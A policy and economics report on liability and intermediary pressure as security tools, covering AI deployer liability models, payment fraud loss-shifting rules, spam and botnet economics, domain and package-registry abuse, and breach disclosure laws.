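Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of AI, which would let the victim collect the whole award from either of them. The victim in the example would get $75,000 from the deployer even if the user were penniless. Because the rule applies only if the deployer bears some fault, jurors might invent some for a rich deployer. In the experiment, though, participants who learned about rules with such thresholds seldom moved their answers across them (10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only about ordinary rules). The proposal doesn't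 help when the blame has shifted to the victim, because the victim's own share of the fault always comes off the award.

The participants were online volunteers who decided alone, without lawyers or other jurors, and none of the stories involved a computer break-in. The study also left out the company that trained the model, on the ground that it and the deployer can settle their shares of liability by contract. Large companies can do that, but a small software firm usually has to accept the provider's terms.

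### When liability comes back as a higher price

A company that becomes liable can also raise its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one provider that sells access to its AI model to several identical firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety measures and compete for customers. At the start, only the firms pay for accidents.

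In an extension of the model, Tsoy moves part of the firm's liability for accidents to the provider. The access fee rises, but safety spending and profits stay the same. Suppose a firm pays a fee of 50 and expects accidents to cost it 10. If the provider becomes liable for 4 of the 10, it charges 54. The firm's total cost is still 60, and the firm and provider together gain as much from a safer model as before.

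This result applies Coase's argument to AI and, like Coase's, depends on the parties bargaining with each other. In this version, the provider and the firms also agree on each firm's safety spending. The model also assumes that charges depend on how much the firm uses the AI and that accidents are too small to threaten any company. Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower fees without changing safety spending.

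Making the provider liable for harm that previously fell on outsiders gives the provider and the firms together more to lose, so they spend more on safety as long as the spending can prevent the harm. If most of the harm is unavoidable, the new liability mainly reduces profits, and safety spending can fall with them. In the example of the four parties, the loss moved from users who couldn't bargain to a provider that could act, so the total dropped from 100 to 25. By contrast, moving a loss from the deployer to the provider may change only who pays if the two already negotiate.

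Bargaining can still leave the provider spending too little on safety. Suppose a safety measure costs the provider 10 and saves each of five firms 3, or 15 in all. The provider has already spent the money when it negotiates fees, so if each firm gives up half of its saving, the provider recovers 7.5 and loses 2.5. It therefore doesn't take the measure, although the firms would have been willing to pay for it together. Minimum safety standards avoid this problem. In Tsoy's model they never reduce safety spending, though very strict ones can drive the provider out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, weak standards could lower safety spending.

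All of this assumes that the liable party charges somebody, but a free package registry has no fee to raise. If it became liable for malicious packages, it would have to find money for better checks, turn contributors away or close, and the people who now use it for free would bear the burden in another form.

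## Fraud losses: rules that made banks and merchants pay

Payment fraud is the longest test of whether shifting a loss to someone leads them to prevent it. Courts, regulators and card companies have shifted fraud losses between customers, banks and shops since the 1980s. Every stolen payment leaves a record of the amount and the accounts involved, so researchers can measure the effects of these shifts more easily than those of most security rules.

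### Who has to prove a disputed withdrawal

In 1980 a New York court believed a bank customer who denied making a cash withdrawal, although the bank's experts said she must have made it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, later required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud.

British customers had no such protection. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) describes how British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them. Anderson called this an "unmeetable burden of proof", since the evidence that might have cleared the customers was in the banks' computers.

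The British approach also kept banks from learning about their own weaknesses. Banks argued that a computer fault would cause disputed withdrawals all over the country. Because most took place near the customer's home or work, they concluded that the customers had been careless. But dishonest branch staff who stole cards also tended to use them nearby, so the banks were blaming customers on the basis of signs of employee theft. With no central record of complaints, they couldn't study the pattern.

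In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million daily cash-machine transactions. Hundreds of customers were suing the banks, and under pressure from the lawsuits the figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson, who was advising the customers, guessed that the true rate was one in 10,000, or 300 a day. That role is a reason to treat the guess with care, but the banks' side had already raised its own figure more than fortyfold.

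American banks had to pay for disputed withdrawals, which encouraged them to invest in cameras and encryption. Some customers lied to get refunds, at an estimated cost of about $15,000 a year to the average bank.

European courts are still deciding what banks and customers must prove in fraud disputes. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarises a ruling of 15 October on a Polish customer who typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. The bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day and can then seek the money back if it proves gross negligence, so the bank bears the loss during the dispute. It may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and tells the authorities.

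### The chip-card shift of October 2015

A liability shift is a rule that moves a loss from one party to another, usually to the one that failed to take a precaution. American card networks such as Visa and Mastercard introduced one through their contracts with banks, which have their own contracts with shops.

Older payment cards store the account details on a magnetic stripe, which a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so a copied stripe is useless at a chip reader. This protection works only if the card has a chip and the shop has a chip reader. Before the rules changed, the bank that issued the card usually covered losses from counterfeit cards. Shops therefore had little reason to buy chip readers, and banks had little reason to issue chip cards that few shops could read.

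From 1 October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop fell as follows:

| Customer's real card | Shop's equipment | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe reader only | Card's bank, as before |
| Stripe only | Chip reader | Card's bank, as before |
| Chip | Stripe reader only | Shop, through its own bank |
| Chip | Chip reader | Card's bank, as before |

The rule changed who bore the loss only when a chip card was used in a shop without a chip reader, but that gave both banks and shops a reason to act. A bank that issued chip cards could pass its losses on to shops with old equipment, and those shops lost more as chip cards spread. Suppose a chip reader costs a shop $60 a year and thieves use counterfeit cards to take $200 of goods there each year. The reader would have saved the shop nothing under the old rule, but under the new one it saves $140 a year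 after its cost.

Chip payments rose from 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in the year of the change to 26.4% the year after, according to the Federal Reserve study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018).

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
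| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| In-person fraud per $1,000 spent | $1.22 | $0.93 |
| Remote fraud per $1,000 spent | $1.55 | $1.87 |
| All card fraud per $1,000 spent | $1.36 | $1.35 |

Counterfeit cards accounted for $2.62 billion of the 2016 total, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud* reports that they made up 44% of card fraud in 2015, which would be about $3.1 billion. Counterfeit fraud therefore fell by roughly a sixth in a year, while fraud with stolen card numbers rose by about a quarter.

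Some of the increase in remote fraud came from more online shopping. The figures imply that remote spending grew by about 11%, which would have added about $0.4 billion of fraud at the 2015 rate. The other $0.8 billion came from a higher rate of fraud per dollar spent. The lower rate in shops saved about $0.9 billion, but the higher remote rate offset nearly all of that.

The liability shift can't be blamed for all of the worsening. Data breaches were also supplying thieves with card numbers, and online fraud might have grown anyway. The 2015 figures already include three months under the new rule, and two years are too few to establish a trend. But the shift clearly didn't reduce total card fraud in its first full year. Online merchants usually bore the loss from stolen card numbers both before and after October 2015. If thieves did move online, part of the banks' saving came at the expense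 of businesses that had no say in the rule.

Visa advertised larger falls in counterfeit fraud than the Federal Reserve reported, of more than 70%, but only at shops that had finished installing chip readers. Those shops would show a large fall even if thieves had just taken their counterfeit cards to shops without chip readers. The Federal Reserve's figures cover the whole market, so they are a better measure of the rule's effect, although they came from a survey of the card networks. The figures do not show who finally bore each loss.

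A chip also doesn't stop a thief who has the real card, unless the shop asks for a PIN. Many American banks issued chip cards that customers confirmed with a signature. In 2015, fraud took $0.40 of every $1,000 in in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, compared with $1.28 of every $1,000 in in-person payments without one. The payments differed in other ways, so the PIN doesn't explain the whole gap. But the liability shift was tied to chips, and it had left PINs, another cheap precaution, largely unused.

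### Britain's refund rule

A scammer who persuades customers to send the money themselves avoids all these protections, because the customer has authorised the payment. British banks call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam, and consumers lost £460 million to such scams in 2023. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund scheme and returned 68% of their customers' losses that year, while firms outside the scheme returned 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee.

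Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund scam victims who paid over Faster Payments, the system that carries most British bank transfers. The customer's bank normally has five business days to pay, and it then recovers half from the bank that received the money. Making the receiving bank pay matters because scammers need accounts to collect the money, and the banks that held those accounts had previously lost almost nothing.

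The rule does not require banks to refund more than £85,000 per claim. Banks may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who did not take enough care, for example because they ignored a specific warning. They can't do either if a customer's vulnerability made it materially harder to resist the scam. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts and ordinary disputes over purchases.

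The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, hired Frontier Economics to evaluate it. The consultancy's *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that losses in the first year were about 21% below the 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. Scam losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent.

The best evidence that the rule contributed comes from comparing firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. Firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, but the gap is large, and banks told Frontier Economics that the rule had prompted or accelerated much of their spending on prevention. However, the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The Payment Systems Regulator's announcement,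 *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, attributes the fall in the number of scams to the policy, whereas Frontier Economics concludes only that the policy caused at least part of the fall in losses.

The true effect could also be larger, because online payments were growing and scammers were getting better AI tools, so losses might have risen without the rule. However, the trade body UK Finance reported more claims in 2025. It counts scams when a bank closes the claim, and investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of those claims probably concern scams from before the rule. For the same reason, it is too early to know whether the rule has reduced investment scams.

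Refund rates depend on which losses are counted. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026, excluding claims that banks judged ineligible. Frontier Economics includes those claims and finds that the rate rose from 54% to 65%. The rate ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they record claims and apply the exceptions differently. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims for the victim's lack of caution, while others never used that exception.

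The banks' total refund bill did not change, because there were fewer losses to refund. They spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves an estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

### Careless customers, blocked payments and displaced fraud

Before the rule began, critics feared that customers who expected a refund would stop taking care. The regulator sees no sign that people are much less careful, and banks have rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution. That rate is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even against customers they consider careless. A survey in January 2025 gives a better reason to doubt the fear. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so few can have become careless because of it, though more might as it becomes better known. Banks rejected 0.5%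 of claims by value as false, and a few banks suspect there are more false claims than they can prove.

Banks also added warnings, holds and extra approval screens, mostly on payments they considered risky. People made more Faster Payments than before, so these measures didn't drive them away from the system. But Frontier Economics did not estimate the cost of delaying honest payments, which the regulator had forecast at £6 million to £25 million a year for consumers. Subtracting that forecast from the estimated net benefit gives a range from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million.

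Displacement, where fraud moves to places a rule doesn't reach, could matter more. After several stable years, losses to scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, its net effect would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even after adding £18 million for prevented scams that victims would have reported late. Frontier Economics considers a net gain more likely because it expects that fraud would have grown without the rule.

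Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but they had been climbing since spring 2023, before the regulator settled the rule. The data behind the £73 million fall already include many of these payments, so subtracting them from that figure would count them twice.

Displacement seems to have been less severe than with American chip cards. At most about half of the British saving reappeared as scams abroad, compared with at most about nine-tenths of the American saving online. The British comparison is rough because the two sets of losses use different dates. A thief with stolen card numbers could shop online immediately, but a scammer who wants money sent abroad has to persuade the victim to make a more unusual payment.

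### Charging telecoms firms and online platforms

British banks argue that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. By value, 30% of APP fraud starts on online platforms and 31% with calls or texts. By number of cases, the platforms' share is 69%. A bank can stop a payment, but it can't take down the advert that led to it. Newer schemes extend the cost to companies earlier in the chain:

| Place | Who may have to pay | What triggers payment | Status in early December 2026 |
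|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sending and receiving banks, half each | An eligible scam, even if neither bank was at fault | In force, with a consultation due in December |
| Singapore | Bank, then telecoms firm | Failure to carry out a listed duty | In force |
| Australia | Banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms | Breach of duties to prevent and respond to scams | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
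| European Union | Banks, which can recover money from platforms | Bank impersonation or a failed name check, with platforms liable if they ignored a report | Awaiting Parliament's final vote |

Singapore's scheme has applied since 16 December 2024, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams* (2024). IMDA, the country's telecoms and media regulator, describes it as a waterfall. A bank that has neglected any of its listed duties pays the victim. If the bank has met them all, the telecoms firm pays if it has neglected one of its own duties, such as filtering scam text messages. If both have met their duties, the victim gets nothing from the scheme.

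Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework is a negligence rule with the precautions listed in advance, so victims bear any losses that those precautions don't prevent. It covers certain phishing scams, in which a thief impersonates a legitimate organisation. In MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), the minister who chairs the central bank said that 79% of scam cases in the first half of 2025 involved transfers that the victims made or authorised themselves. Most Singaporean cases therefore resemble the scams that the British rule covers.

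The banks must block or hold transfers for at least 24 hours when someone is rapidly draining a large balance. The minister said this had already inconvenienced honest customers and that many of the transactions banks flag turn out to be legitimate. The minister's reply included no figure for the cost of those delays.

Australia will impose duties on banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms. *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the regulator in charge of the banks' part, gives 1 September 2026 as the deadline for these companies to join a single complaints service, where victims will be able to complain about all three kinds of company. Gilbert + Tobin (2026), an Australian law firm, reports penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and a right for victims to sue for damages.

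The Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026) also proposes automatic refunds for verified losses under A$3,000, to avoid the cost of investigating small claims. It is sensible to limit the search for who was at fault, since three companies that each spent A$500 arguing over a A$1,000 loss would together spend more than the amount lost. Nobody knows yet whether the framework reduces fraud. Guidance on it was still changing in October, when *AFCA’s expanded scam powers raise new questions for insurance brokers* (San Jose, 2026) put Australian scam losses at A$2.18 billion.

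The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) says that European rules would require banks to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank, usually within 15 business days and subject to conditions. Banks would also have to check that the payee's name matches the account number on every transfer, and cover the loss if that check fails. According to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*, an online platform would have to compensate a bank that has refunded a victim if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

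EU governments adopted the European text by 27 votes to none on 29 October (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. According to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), the rules will apply 21 months after the law enters into force, except the name-check rules, which will apply after 27 months. If the law is published in January 2027, most of the rules would apply from about November 2028.

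### Where moving the loss worked

The successful rules shifted losses to a party that victims could identify and that could afford to pay. A customer disputing a withdrawal knew which bank to pursue, and the victim of a fraudulent British bank transfer can identify two, because the record names both accounts. But British cash-machine customers in the 1980s also had to prove the bank's mistake, so knowing which bank to pursue did not help them. The US rule and the European court's ruling put the burden of proof on the party with the records. Scams are harder to trace back to a platform, which may explain why the European text makes the platform's liability depend on a prior report.

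Most British payment firms could bear the cost of refunds. Their annual refund bills mostly fell, or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, though one firm's rose by 2.6%. The £85,000 cap limits what a single claim can cost a small firm, but refunds within the cap still cover over 95% of the value of eligible losses.

The party made to pay also needs an effective way to reduce fraud. American shops could buy a chip reader, and British banks could watch the accounts that received stolen money. Losses fell most at the firms that had done least before, where cheap improvements were probably still available. The minister in Singapore described a harder task, distinguishing transfers made by deceived customers from those customers really want, and even sophisticated systems struggle with it. A bank made liable for deceived customers' transfers may find it cheaper to delay many honest payments than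 to spot the few bad ones.

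## Spam, botnets and abused names: acting on intermediaries

Fraud rules make a bank or a shop pay for losses it could have prevented. Another way to raise attackers' costs is to press the few firms that supply a service attackers need. These firms, called intermediaries, serve both honest customers and criminals. They include banks, internet providers, package registries and sellers of domain names (internet names such as example.com). Researchers have traced attackers' reliance on intermediaries most fully for spam.

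### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Most spam comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured what one botnet, Storm, could earn. The researchers ran eight of the relay machines that passed on orders from Storm's controllers, and changed the orders so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The copy of the online pharmacy recorded attempts to buy but took no card details.

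Over 26 days the infected computers sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails through those relays. Visitors came from about 10,500 internet addresses, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88, or about $7.80 per million emails.

At the time, criminals charged a little under $80 to send a million emails, ten times what the emails brought in. Spammers usually sell on behalf of an online shop that keeps about half the price, so a spammer who paid the market rate would have lost over $23,000 on this campaign. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's owners ran it themselves, at little more than the cost of employing two or three programmers. From the roughly 1.5% of the botnet they observed, they estimate that the whole campaign would have sold $3.5 million of goods a year if it had run without pause. Because their figures come from only 28 sales, they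 warn against applying them to other campaigns.

Spam costs other people far more than it earns. If 1% of the recipients of a million spam emails each spend one second deleting theirs, they lose almost three hours in total, worth $56 at $20 an hour, while the spammer's sales are $7.80.

Filters alone didn't put spammers out of business, despite their thin margins. Sending one more email costs a botnet's owner almost nothing, so spammers responded to better filters by sending more. Defenders needed to attack something that was expensive for spammers to replace.

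### Three banks

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for that weak point by following spam from the email to the delivered parcel. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months of 2010 and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The bank that issued their payment cards helped them see which banks collected the money for the sellers.

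They argued that the damage from losing a service has two parts:

damage = cost of replacing the service + sales lost until the replacement works

| Service | How concentrated it was | What replacing it took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian seller had supplied almost 40% of the names | Under $1 per name in bulk |
| Web hosting | One Romanian firm hosted just over 10% of the sites | As little as $30 a month, or $5 to $200 per 1,000 hijacked computers |
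| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | At least five days, often weeks, with money held back by the payment firm |

An intermediary's market share alone is a poor guide to whether acting against it will stop spammers, who may be able to replace it quickly. Closing the largest seller of domain names would have disrupted almost 40% of the names advertised in spam, but spammers could have bought new ones elsewhere the same day. Banks were harder to replace, because few would knowingly handle sales of spam-advertised goods and opening an account with one took time. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four more months and found that many merchants had switched banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

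The banks were in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, where selling the goods may not have been illegal. Levchenko and colleagues therefore suggested that customers' banks in America could refuse to pay the listed banks for certain kinds of goods, as they already did for some online gambling. A few test purchases would be enough to update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

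### What happened when the accounts closed

Card networks and brand owners soon tried a version of this. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk sellers and raised its fines for banks that served illegal ones. A brand owner could buy a fake from a website and report the purchase to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act.

Members of the same research group followed 40 spam-related businesses for about two years, completing 429 orders. They also obtained records of complaints, so they could compare what happened after a seller stopped using an account that had drawn a complaint and one that hadn't:

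| Next order from the same seller | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful payment | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks and hardly raised the share that stopped taking payments. The cost asymmetry still favoured the defenders, because a test purchase of a few tens of dollars could lead to a seller losing its account, and usually also the money the bank was holding back, sometimes over $1 million.

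Persistence seems to have mattered. One large software maker pursued every seller of pirated programs and every new account they opened. After complaints, 6 of 16 software sellers' accounts were not successfully replaced, compared with 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts, where the complaints were less thorough. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support them. Several software operations announced they were closing, and one pharmacy marketer complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

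The sellers also adapted. Some demanded a scan of a photo ID to keep out test buyers, and one marketer then reported completing only about 10% of orders. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand. Pharmacies began to disguise their sales as cosmetics or groceries. The share of their payments carrying the wrong category rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% in the last two months of the study.

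Spam fell sharply over the same period, from a peak of 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion by 2012, according to figures from the security firm Symantec cited in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016). Payment pressure can't explain the whole drop, because police and technology companies were also shutting down large botnets.

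The same method has also worked against criminal services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that undermining their payment accounts could limit their operations.

Cutting off card payments works when customers can choose not to buy. Spam shops that lost their card accounts tried Bitcoin with little success, since few people would learn to use it to buy pills. Ransomware victims have a much stronger reason to learn, so card networks can do little about that crime. AI can make advertising cheaper for shops that depend on cards, but they still need a bank willing to process their payments.

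### Internet providers and infected computers

A botnet also needs infected computers, and their owners have little reason to clean them, since the spam goes to other people. An owner's internet provider is better placed to act because it can match an internet address to a name and a telephone number. But estimates of the number of providers range from 4,000 to 100,000, too many to bring into an agreement.

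van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, found that a government would need to reach only a few of them. They used a spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody had ever used, so that almost everything it received was spam. Between 2005 and 2008 it received 63 billion messages from 138 million internet addresses. Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses and 50 for over half. Adding the next 150 providers brought in only another eight percentage points.

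Providers of similar size differed about a hundredfold in how many spam-sending addresses they had, and often more than tenfold even within the same country. The same 34 providers were among the worst 50 in all four years. Since competitors under the same laws had far fewer such addresses, the worst providers could probably have done more. Address counts don't exactly match computer counts, because providers reassign addresses, but the patterns also held for daily averages.

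One internet provider with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 owners of infected computers a month. If 1% of its customers had infected machines, a low estimate at the time, contacting them all once would have taken over three years. Providers had little motive to do more. If each call costs a provider $20 and it makes $5 a month in profit from each customer, one call uses up four months' profit from that customer, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who receive less spam. The provider does gain something, because other networks may block its email if it sends too much spam, and its customers then call to complain.

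Anderson and others proposed in 2008 that providers should pay fixed damages if they were slow to deal with infected machines. Several countries chose cooperation instead. Germany opened a partly government-funded centre in 2010 that worked with providers to warn customers and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. In the Netherlands, nine providers helped set up AbuseHUB, which collects reports of infected machines and passes them to the right network. Its members serve over 90% of the Dutch broadband market.

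Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tested whether such national schemes sped up cleaning. They studied Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that began infecting Windows machines in late 2008. Defenders soon cut it off from its makers, who abandoned it, so any later fall in infections reflected cleaning or replacement rather than a change in the attackers' plans. Six years later, nearly a million machines were still infected. Across 62 countries, the national centres had "no visible impact" on how fast the number fell. Countries with more developed computing and less unlicensed software did better. Infected machines even seemed to be cleaned more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

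Conficker is a hard test for the centres because providers may have ignored an infection that no longer did anything, and much of Germany's response came before its centre opened. But a dormant infection is still a sign of an unprotected computer, and The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the Conficker machines also belonged to another botnet, GameOver Zeus. *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (Internet Governance Project, 2010) had summarised earlier research as suggesting that government efforts help, but the Conficker results suggest that a list of infected customers and a helpline aren't enough if the provider has no stake in the outcome.

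### Names that cost a dollar

Conficker also shows when control over domain names can work. Each infected computer tried 250 new names a day, looking for instructions. Its makers needed to register only one, while defenders had to block them all. A later version chose from 50,000 names a day, spread over more than 100 endings such as .com. At $1 a name, defenders would have had to spend $50,000 a day to counter a $1 purchase.

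The organisations that run those domain endings cooperated by withholding the names, which they could do without buying them. This mostly worked, although small errors twice let the worm's makers reach some of the machines. It was possible only because researchers had worked out in advance which names the worm would try. A package registry can likewise reserve names that AI models invent, if someone has listed them. Spammers can't be blocked this way because they will use any name.

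The alternative is to make every name more expensive. In December 2009 China's national registry began requiring paper copies of a business licence and identity documents for names ending in .cn. If the paperwork costs $10 per name, an honest business pays $10 once and keeps the name for years, while a spammer who uses up 1,000 names a month pays $10,000 a month.

But spammers can switch to another ending, and many moved to Russia's .ru. This is consistent with Levchenko and colleagues' finding that one Russian seller accounted for almost 40% of the names in late 2010. Their earlier research found that spammers quickly worked around action by individual sellers. The Chinese rule also kept private individuals from registering .cn names until 2012.

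A rule that covers many domain endings at once leaves attackers fewer places to move. In April 2024, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, changed its contracts to require sellers and registries to act when they have good evidence that someone is using a name for phishing, malware or a botnet. ICANN reported that its enforcement work in the first six months led to the suspension of over 2,700 names. At $1 each, attackers could replace them for about $2,700. The count leaves out names that sellers suspended without ICANN's involvement, and it doesn't measure whether abuse fell. The contracts don't cover national endings such as .cn and .ru.

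### The right to publish a package

Package registries are in a stronger position than sellers of domain names. Most JavaScript programmers install from npm and most Python programmers from PyPI, so an attacker who wants to reach them can't just move to another registry. Because programmers trust established packages, the right to publish under an existing name is worth more to an attacker than a new name.

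In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing publishing passwords. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for these passwords and used them to release infected versions of the programmer's own packages, which spread the worm to other programmers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that the worm had compromised over 500 packages. A second version infected hundreds more in November.

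A simple model, similar to those for diseases, shows what a publishing rule can do:

growth per round = usable passwords stolen per infected package × packages each password controls

Suppose, with invented figures, that every two infected packages yield one usable password and that each password controls four packages. The number of new infections then doubles each round, and one infected package leads to a total of 63 after five rounds. If three-quarters of maintainers stop storing passwords that a thief could use, each infected package leads to an average of only 0.5 new infections per round, and the worm dies out after infecting about two packages on average. The remaining quarter of maintainers also benefit without changing anything, so a registry has more reason than any one maintainer to require the change.

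Two-factor login is the best-known protection against stolen passwords. PyPI has required it from everyone who publishes since the start of 2024, and npm began requiring it from maintainers of popular packages in 2022. But many projects release new versions automatically, with nobody present to type a code. The registries let these projects use stored passwords that skipped the second step, and the worm collected those passwords.

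Attackers can also steal a login code. Days before the worm appeared, a maintainer of several very popular npm packages typed a password and a login code into a fake npm website. The attackers used them to publish malicious versions of packages that together had over two billion downloads a week. A physical security key would have stopped this, because it checks the website's address before it responds.

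"Trusted publishing" removes the need for a stored password. The registry accepts releases from a build service that the maintainer has approved, and the service receives a credential that expires within minutes or hours. PyPI introduced this in 2023 and npm in July 2025. After the September worm, GitHub, which owns npm, announced that it would push maintainers towards trusted publishing and limit how long stored passwords last. It cancelled the old long-lived passwords on 9 December, after the second worm, so that attack doesn't show whether the new rules work.

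An earlier attack shows that trusted publishing does not protect against a compromised build system. In December 2024 attackers planted code in the automated build system of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package on PyPI. Trusted publishing released the malicious version as genuine because the approved service had built it. The attackers then published a second batch with an old stored password that the project no longer needed. Trusted publishing would have stopped the second batch if the project had deleted that password, but stopping the first required a better-protected build system.

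Waiting to install new releases protects users when a malicious one gets through. In September 2025 pnpm, a tool for installing npm packages, added a setting that blocks any version younger than a chosen age. The malicious versions of the popular packages were available for about two hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided them all. Security firms scan new releases automatically, so detection doesn't depend entirely on other users becoming victims first.

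Unlike a waiting period for new packages, a delay on new versions also holds back security fixes. Attackers reached the OpenEMR decoys within a day of the flaws becoming public, so even a one-day wait can matter. A company can exempt urgent fixes, but then an attacker who controls a package has a reason to label a malicious version as an urgent fix. Someone has to check that exempted versions are real fixes, and small firms may not have anyone who can.

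### Pressure that fades, and honest customers who pay

The effect of pressure on an intermediary can also fade. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts to learn how sellers created them, then helped Twitter find millions more. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts they bought no longer worked on delivery. Two weeks later, only 50% failed, and prices hadn't changed. The software maker that kept pursuing each new bank account had more lasting success.

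Intermediaries also make mistakes, and the cost usually falls on their honest customers. Suppose a seller of domain names receives 1,000 complaints a month, 50 of them wrong, and a wrongful suspension costs an honest business $2,000. Suspending every name without checking would cost those businesses $100,000 a month. Checking every complaint would cost the seller $10,000 a month, and it would gain only the 50 customers it kept, who each bring in perhaps $1 a year. A rule that punishes the seller for acting too slowly, but not for acting wrongly, will therefore produce too many suspensions.

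In June 2014 a US court let Microsoft take control of over 20 domain names belonging to No-IP, a company whose service gives home computers and small servers a fixed name. Criminals were using the service to control infected machines. Microsoft intended to block only the criminals, but a technical error cut off many others. No-IP said about 1.8 million customers lost service.

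## Breach disclosure, product liability and insurance

Rules for banks, internet providers and registries make attacks harder to carry out or profit from. Governments can also put pressure on organisations that lose people's data and companies that make faulty software. US states require organisations to disclose breaches, and the European Union will soon make software companies liable for some of the harm their products cause. Researchers who find flaws and insurers who cover losses add to this pressure.

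### Letters about stolen data

A breach notification law requires an organisation that loses personal data to tell the people concerned. California's law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had one. These laws could reduce harm by prompting people to cancel their cards or freeze their credit files, which stops a thief from borrowing in their name. They could also give companies a reason to protect data better, because letters, helplines and bad publicity cost them money.

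States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, could compare the change in identity-theft complaints in states that had passed a law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't. They used complaints sent to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. States with more identity theft did not adopt the laws sooner, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

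Romanosky and colleagues reported a reduction of 6.1% in their published article and 5.7% in a draft. In an earlier draft, with data up to 2007, they found a reduction of only about 2%. Schneier discussed that earlier draft in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* in 2008.

The 5.7% estimate implies savings of about $87 million a year, with a plausible range of $25 million to $150 million. This covers only reported thefts, about 240,000 a year, while a survey estimated that there were 8.9 million victims in 2005. If unreported thefts fell at the same rate, the savings would exceed $3 billion. Most of the savings would go to banks and shops, because consumers lost only $422 of the average $6,383 stolen.

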